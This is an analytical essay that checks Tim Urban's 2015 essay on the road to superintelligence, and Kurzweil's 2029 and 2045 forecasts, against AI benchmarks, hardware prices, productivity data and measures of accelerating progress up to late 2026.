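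Even a careful grading depends on how the graders count predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's volunteers had to score this as two predictions, so Kurzweil got one wrong and one right, even though the technology never came. However, some of the predictions graded false may only have been early.

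Muehlhauser's "vague guess" was that Kurzweil's record was "pretty impressive", though less so than Kurzweil believed, and that he deserved credit for writing down so many specific predictions when other futurists hadn't. Luu later scored several futurists in *Futurist predictions* and gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. Different graders' percentages aren't comparable, but getting a third of predictions right may be respectable for a futurist.

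Kurzweil's accuracy by subject matters more here than his overall score. In a comment on *Assessing Kurzweil*, a reader who had graded the 2009 predictions said that Kurzweil overestimated changes in hardware and biology but did much better on software. If that is right, his record supports the 2029 date more than the 2045 one.

The two dates that Muehlhauser doubted, for nanotechnology and for reverse-engineering the brain, are also among the weaker ones. Neither deadline has passed, but both predictions look very likely to fail. Machines that build things atom by atom had not arrived by December 2026, with three years of the 2020s left. Urban wrote that researchers had just emulated a tiny flatworm's brain, and that an ant's and then a mouse's might follow. Muehlhauser replied to the flatworm claim, "No we haven't." In 2024, researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's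 brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. The human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many, and even a complete diagram wouldn't explain how it works.

### From picture books to unsolved mathematics

Urban wrote in 2015 that calculus and translation were "mind-numbingly easy" for a computer, while vision and movement were "insanely hard". His examples of hard tasks included telling a dog from a cat and understanding a paragraph in a six-year-old's picture book. The first example was already out of date, because a year earlier the winning program in a contest on the data-science website Kaggle had sorted photographs of dogs and cats with almost 99% accuracy. The second was still fair, since no program could yet understand a story.

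GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, was a big step towards that. Users could show it a few examples of a new task, and it would often continue correctly without further training, which researchers call few-shot learning. Earlier systems had usually needed separate training for each task. GPT-3 also reversed Urban's list of easy and hard things, because it wrote fluent paragraphs but was poor at arithmetic. OpenAI's paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), reports that the model added two-digit numbers perfectly but got only about one in ten five-digit sums right.

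Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42, a gold-medal score, at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Olympiad problems are difficult, but their setters already know the answers. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts the forecast that AI would reach gold-medal standard as having come true.

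In 2026, AI began solving problems whose answers nobody knew. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem using about 10,000 AI agents over 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work. OpenAI denies this. In November, the Riemann hypothesis was proved using AI. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. An internal model found the argument, and Anthropic's researchers confirmed it.

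Proofs are unusually easy to check, so success in mathematics might be weak evidence of ability in other kinds of thinking. ARC-AGI-3 instead tests whether a model can work out what to do in unfamiliar interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup. Astra reached 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

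Medicine offers a test closer to professional work. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study in which the company's system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from a medical journal, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians scored 47%. Hard journal cases often call for a specialist, so the comparison may be unfair to generalists, but this objection applies much less to the emergency cases.

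### Where AI still falls short

Software is one of AI's strongest areas, but models still fall well short of a realistic standard. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, tests whether a project's maintainer would accept an AI-written change. A maintainer might reject a working change, for example because it is hard to read or doesn't fit the rest of the project. The best score in Anthropic's November comparison was 49.1%, by Claude Fable 5.2.

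Models are also weak at judging ideas. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and a third scored below it. General progress in AI had not improved results on this test, even though models had become capable of original proofs in the meantime.

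Driverless cars are the most advanced use of AI in physical work. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week on city streets, and its own analysis of over 270 million miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. But in November 2026, California barred its cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide. Even if the cars are safer than people on average, they can still mishandle situations that almost any driver would understand. Driving is also a narrow physical job, done on mapped roads with rules, while nursing, plumbing and cooking require hands that can adapt to different surroundings every day.

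### Testing the record against the two definitions

Urban defines AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can, so a single clear failure rules it out. If "a human" includes specialists, AGI had not arrived by December 2026, because AI systems failed at judging research proposals and at writing code that maintainers would accept.

The answer is less clear if the comparison is with an ordinary adult, who couldn't do either of those things. ARC-AGI-3 is then the best evidence of a remaining gap, but only if one rejects Astra's 100% with an adapted setup. There may also be everyday tasks that nobody has turned into a benchmark, as the construction closure suggests. Finally, Urban's definition describes one machine, whereas the record above combines several systems, some of them internal to the companies that made them.

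The survey's standard for HLMI is more clearly unmet, because too many of the "most human professions" it has to cover involve physical work that no machine can yet do. If those professions were left out, the question would be closer but still unsettled. MAI-DxO did better than physicians at diagnosis, but physicians also examine patients, explain the options and deal with whatever goes wrong afterwards. For desk jobs, the answer depends on whether a machine that is better at the main task but fails unpredictably at others counts as doing the job as well as a typical worker. Employers would probably say that it doesn't yet.

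Even so, Kurzweil's 2029 date is a stronger forecast than it was in 2015. The remaining intellectual gaps are narrow compared with the distance from five-digit sums to the Riemann hypothesis, and three years remained. His version requiring expertise in every field is harder to meet, because the *TASTE* results show that progress in one skill doesn't guarantee progress in another.

### Why 2045 is a different kind of forecast

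Little of this progress bears directly on the biological and nanotechnological parts of Kurzweil's 2045 prediction. A computer can check a proof within hours, and a developer can run thousands of attempts at once, but an implant that links a brain to the cloud needs surgery, materials that last in the body, and years of monitoring for harm. Muehlhauser made the general point in 2015 that learning sometimes means waiting for a slow natural process, however fast the machine is.

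Kurzweil replies that simulation will replace much of the waiting. He told Science Friday that Moderna had used AI to find its COVID vaccine in two days, with simulated trials instead of human ones. Moderna did settle on the design within days in January 2020, but even in an emergency, testing took most of a year. It included a trial with about 30,000 volunteers, and US regulators authorised the vaccine that December. Kurzweil's other example, the AI system AlphaFold 2, is stronger. It worked out the shapes of about 200 million proteins, compared with about 170,000 that scientists had previously determined. This saves years of laboratory work, though doctors can't tell from a protein's shape what a drug will do to a patient. If simulations became accurate enough to predict that, progress in AI would start to count as evidence for 2045.

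His forecast for ageing will provide an earlier test. In 2024 Kurzweil said that medical progress was giving people back about four months of life expectancy for each year they lived, and that this would reach a full year between 2029 and 2035. Gefen (2026) reports in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* that by July 2026 he was naming 2032, and that scientists were intrigued but far from convinced. The four-month gain would have to triple in eight years. A miss would weaken the case for 2045 even if AGI had arrived on time.

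The merger also depends on whether people want it. Kurzweil compares brain links to phones, which everyone now carries everywhere though few people expected to. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whom Fortune quotes alongside him, warns that after too many changes to a brain, "the person who remains may not even be you". Someone who shares that worry could refuse an implant even if it worked well.

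## The Die Progress Unit and the claim of accelerating progress

Kurzweil's dates depend on progress continuing to speed up, and Urban opens the essay with a thought experiment meant to show that it always has. He imagines showing a man from 1750 the world of 2015, where cars, phones and live sport from a thousand miles away might shock him to death. Urban calls the amount of change needed to cause such a death a Die Progress Unit (DPU). If the man then brought someone from 1500 to see 1750, the visitor would be impressed but would survive. To find someone who would die of shock, he would have to go back to about 12,000 BC, before farming. A hunter-gatherer from that time would in turn have to go back more than 100,000 years, to people without fire or language.

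The intervals therefore shrink from over 100,000 years to about 12,000, and then to a couple of centuries. Urban writes that if Kurzweil is right, the next might take only a couple of decades, and 2030 would shock us as much as 2015 shocked the man from 1750. Kurzweil calls this pattern the Law of Accelerating Returns. On this view, more advanced societies advance faster because they have more knowledge and better tools.

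### What the shrinking intervals imply

In the talk that Knowledge at Wharton covered, Urban described the shrinking DPUs as exponential progress. If a DPU is a fixed proportional gain, such as a tenfold increase, shrinking DPUs imply faster than exponential growth, because steady exponential growth would make every DPU the same length. If DPUs kept shrinking by a constant factor, their lengths would add up to a finite total, as 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2, so infinitely many would fit before a particular date.

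Urban's numbers put that date very close. Getting from 100,000 years to 15 in three steps means dividing by about 19 each time. At that rate, the DPU after 2030 would take under ten months, the next one about two weeks, and infinitely many would be over before the end of the year. Nobody, including Urban, believes this. If the intervals merely halved after 2030, they would add up to 15 years and end in 2045. Kurzweil also predicts the singularity for 2045, but this is a coincidence, since he derived his date from computing power.

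If the absolute amount of change is what kills the visitor, exponential growth does shorten the intervals, but only modestly. However slowly it started, a single steady exponential could make the third DPU at most 1.7 times shorter than the second, and Urban's is about 45 times shorter. To fit his history, the growth rate must have jumped at least once, presumably during the Industrial Revolution. That matches Holden Karnofsky's account on his blog, Cold Takes, that economic growth has accelerated greatly over the long run but stayed fairly steady for the last few generations. A past jump is a much weaker reason to expect another by 2030 than a smooth curve would be.

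A bigger problem is that nobody can measure a DPU. A reader in the Boing Boing forum thread *"The Road to Superintelligence," meaty long-read on future of artificial intelligence* complained that Urban's graph of human progress had no units. Urban also chose the endpoints. He starts his intervals just before the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which guarantees a large contrast, and ends the last one in 2015 because that was when he was writing. The man from 1750 might already have died of shock at the trains, telephones and electric light of 1900, in which case that DPU would have taken 150 years and the next would have begun in 1900.

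### Kurzweil's centuries of progress

Kurzweil says in Edge's *The Singularity* that the rate of progress doubles every decade. In a passage reprinted in the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Ray Kurzweil on Accelerating Change*, he says that the 20th century amounted to 20 years of change at today's rate. Urban takes "today" to mean 2000 and reports Kurzweil's estimate that another 20th century's worth of progress had happened by 2014 and that one more would follow by 2021.

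The dates roughly follow from the assumptions. If the rate of progress in 2000 is 1 and doubles every ten years, progress over the next *t* years is 14.4 × (2^(*t*/10) − 1), measured in years at the 2000 rate. This reaches 20 after 12.5 years and 40 after 19, so the two extra centuries of progress are complete around 2013 and 2019. Kurzweil gave Edge a figure of 25 years instead of 20, which gives 2014 and 2021 almost exactly.

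But neither figure follows from a rate of progress that doubled every decade throughout the 20th century. With that doubling, the whole century's progress would equal only 14.4 years at the rate of 2000, so the doubling must have been slower in the past. Kurzweil's best-known claim, that the 21st century will bring a thousand times as much progress as the 20th, restates the doubling rule, because ten doublings in a century multiply progress by 1,024.

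Whether two centuries' worth of progress happened between 2000 and 2021 depends on what is measured. US life expectancy rose from about 47 years to 77 during the 20th century, but in 2021, during the pandemic, it was slightly lower than in 2000. Computing power grew enormously over the same two decades. A single figure for progress requires a decision about how much each of these counts, and changing the weights can produce almost any answer.

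Urban's time traveller can be used as a rough test. On Kurzweil's arithmetic, the world should have changed as much between 2015 and about 2026 as it did between 1750 and 2015. A visitor from 2015 would certainly be astonished by AI that proves famous conjectures and by driverless taxis. But Urban judged the visitor from 1500 by how they would react to everyday life in 1750. The homes, roads, clothes and aircraft of 2026 would look familiar to someone from 2015, so they would probably survive the shock.

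### Has progress outside computing slowed?

Urban also claims that more changed between 1985 and 2015 than between 1955 and 1985. Muehlhauser replied that this is "heavily debated". He wrote that it might be true of information technology but false of most other areas, such as energy and transport. He cited the economists Tyler Cowen and Robert Gordon, the investor Peter Thiel and the physicist Jonathan Huebner, who all argue that innovation in general has slowed. Airliners, for example, fly no faster than they did in the 1960s. Gordon argues that electric light, running water and the car changed daily life more than anything since.

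Muehlhauser also lists critics of these arguments, including Scott Alexander, John Smart and George Gilder. A common reply to the pessimists is that economic statistics undercount gains in quality and miss most of the value of free services such as online maps. That is fair, but free services would have to be worth a great deal for the statistics to miss a rate of progress that doubles every decade.

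US productivity growth has not doubled in this way. Output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That is close to the average since the 1940s. If productivity growth had doubled every decade since 2000, it would now be six times as fast, at well over 10% a year. One year's figure is noisy, and businesses can take decades to reorganise around a new technology, as factories did with electric motors. So the 2.1% figure shows only that AI's effects on output per hour were still small, not that they will remain so. Muehlhauser thought that most of what Urban says doesn't depend on this debate. That is true of the AGI date, since AI could advance quickly even if the rest of the economy grew slowly.

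### The $1,000 computer

Only one of the essay's forecasts about acceleration is precise enough to score. Urban used Kurzweil's estimate that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second and wrote that $1,000 bought about 10¹³ in 2015, a thousandth of a brain. According to *The Path to Superintelligent AI* (Pant, 2025), Urban put the share at a millionth in 2005, a billionth in 1995 and a trillionth in 1985. Another thousandfold gain would let $1,000 buy a brain's worth of computing by 2025.

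A thousandfold gain in ten years requires a doubling every year. But Urban also cites Moore's law, under which computing power doubles about every two years. At that rate, it would grow only 32-fold in a decade, to about 3 × 10¹⁴ by 2025.

The answer depends on numerical precision, meaning how many bits the computer uses to store each number. Scientific and graphics work often uses 32 bits. Trained AI models can often run on as few as 4, which allow only 16 different values. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5080, a graphics card launched in January 2025 at $999, makes a convenient comparison:

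| | Calculations per second for about $1,000 |
|---|---|
| Urban's figure for 2015 | 10¹³ |
| Urban's forecast for 2025 | 10¹⁶ |
| Doubling every two years from 2015 | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| RTX 5080, 32-bit | 5.6 × 10¹³ |
| RTX 5080, 4-bit, counting skipped zeros | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ |

The forecast was too high by a factor of about 180 at 32-bit precision and nearly 6 at 4-bit precision. The 32-bit figure is also well below what doubling every two years would have produced. Even this comparison favors the forecast, because a graphics card isn't a whole computer. In the timeline Computerwoche printed, Kurzweil himself predicted that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second even earlier, in 2020.

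Urban's starting point was probably too high as well. AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* (2015) gives a price at which $1,000 bought about 3 × 10¹¹ operations per second, but the best $999 gaming card of that year performed between 6 and 7 × 10¹². AI Impacts also reports estimates of the brain's computing power ranging from about 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ operations per second. By the lowest estimate, a $999 card had already passed the brain by 2025, but by the highest it was still billions of times too slow. The price forecast was therefore wrong, but it is still uncertain whether $1,000 buys as much computing power as the brain has.

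### How AI advanced instead

AI advanced quickly even though the hardware forecast failed, mainly because companies spent much more on computation. A chart of how much computation $1,000 buys couldn't predict that spending. The computation used to train the leading systems doubled about every six months for a decade, a millionfold increase. Even if each dollar bought a hundred times as much computation by the end of the decade, that would leave a 10,000-fold increase to explain. Companies achieved it largely by buying far more chips and running them for longer.

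*Halfway to the Singularity* cites a 2011 estimate that shows the same effect. The world's total computing capacity grew 42-fold from 1986 to 1993, 81-fold from 1993 to 2000 and 130-fold from 2000 to 2007. This acceleration is measured in a real unit and supports Kurzweil's claim about information technology. But the total rises when people buy more machines as well as when machines get better.

The software also came from an approach Urban hadn't listed. GPT-3 and its successors were produced by training a network to predict enormous amounts of text. Urban's three routes to AGI were copying the brain, imitating evolution by breeding programs that perform well, and building a computer that researches AI and improves itself. He mentioned artificial neural networks as an example of copying the brain. Muehlhauser objected that they resemble the brain "only in the most basic sense" and probably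 weren't the kind of insight AGI would need. Every leading model is now a neural network, so Urban's example was better than Muehlhauser thought, but neither foresaw how much scale would contribute.

### Where acceleration has shown up

Urban complained that people forecast by extending a straight line, when they should expect the rate of progress to rise. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether AI progress has sped up by comparing how well straight lines and steeper curves predicted data they hadn't been fitted to. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. Epoch AI attributes this acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

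The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR originally found that it doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the doubling time for recent models is about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

The missing unit is a problem here too, because an improvement from one-hour tasks to two-hour ones may not be the same size as one from ten hours to twenty. Todd explains in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that many people expect the curve to steepen because a model that can plan and correct its own mistakes over several weeks may need little more skill to keep going for months. A model that never got stuck would have an infinite time horizon without being infinitely capable. The measurements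 are also nearing their upper limit. When the record was 12 hours, Fox noted in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that this was close to the longest METR could measure, so the latest points were especially noisy.

In November 2026 METR analysed OpenAI's published record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen before and doesn't depend on a choice of tasks. METR calculated that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. This is striking evidence of acceleration, but it covers less than a year at one company, and the loss was measured only on OpenAI's own code. It is also unclear how much a given fall in loss improves a model's abilities.

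### AI that works on AI

Part of the acceleration may come from Urban's third route, AI that redesigns itself. Muehlhauser pointed out that almost nobody was working directly on this when Urban wrote. In February, METR (2026) reported that newer models seemed to speed up software developers, whereas models from early 2025 had slowed experienced developers down. A July review, also by METR (2026), cites researchers' own estimates that AI makes them about two or four times as productive, but warns that such reports need great caution and that accurate experiments are very hard to run.

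Even if the fourfold figure is accurate, overall progress may not be four times as fast. If AI does half of a project four times as fast and the other half takes as long as before, the whole project goes only 1.6 times as fast. That makes METR's estimate of doubled progress at Anthropic easier to reconcile with the larger claims from individual researchers.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed the unusually high score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and investment.

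A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Both statements could be true if the lab needed AI's help just to keep up its old pace as easy improvements ran out. The doubters in Urban's essay predicted something like this when they said each step would be harder than the last. But a measured index is better evidence about speed than a remark in an interview.

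OpenAI gave its agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and estimates that they completed 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. Researchers may have handed over harder tasks as the agents improved, so the true gain could be larger. People still had to do or redo more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and longer projects are probably harder to delegate.

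### From a four-year-old to superintelligence in hours

Urban's most dramatic scenario is an extreme version of the third route. In the passage that Kottke reprinted, AI takes decades to understand the world as well as a four-year-old does. Within an hour of that, it produces a theory uniting general relativity and quantum mechanics. Ninety minutes later, it is 170,000 times more intelligent than a human. Each improvement makes the system better at improving itself, so the gains accelerate. Urban presented this as something that could happen, and Muehlhauser noted that it was a minority view. The surveyed experts gave superintelligence only a 10% chance of arriving within two years of human-level machines.

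AI has not developed in that order. By late 2026 it had solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations, but a four-year-old was still better than any robot at finding a toy in an unfamiliar, messy room. Because AI surpassed adults at some tasks years before matching small children at others, there was no single moment when it reached a child's level and could take off from there.

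The measured speed-ups are also tiny by comparison. METR's estimate for Anthropic is a twofold speed-up, so a year's progress takes six months. Fitting even ten years of research into 90 minutes would require a speed-up of about 58,000 times.

Urban's scenario could still come true later, because it starts from a machine with general intelligence, which had not arrived by December 2026. The best argument for a sudden leap is that the remaining human work limits the speed of the whole process. If people still do a tenth of the research at their old speed, research overall can go at most ten times as fast, however good the AI is. Automating that last tenth would remove the limit at once. In Part 2 of his Wait But Why post, Urban describes a version closer to this, in which a machine might take years to rise through the levels of intelligence around a chimpanzee's but needs only hours per step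 once it is well above ours.

Computing power would still be a limit. Training a large model takes weeks or months, so a leap within hours would have to come from improvements that need no long training run. A Google DeepMind paper from June 2026, *From AGI to ASI*, describes a slower path. As 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026) reports, even if no single model ever passed human level, 1,000 copies multiplying tenfold each year would become 100 million after five years, and together they could amount to a superintelligence.
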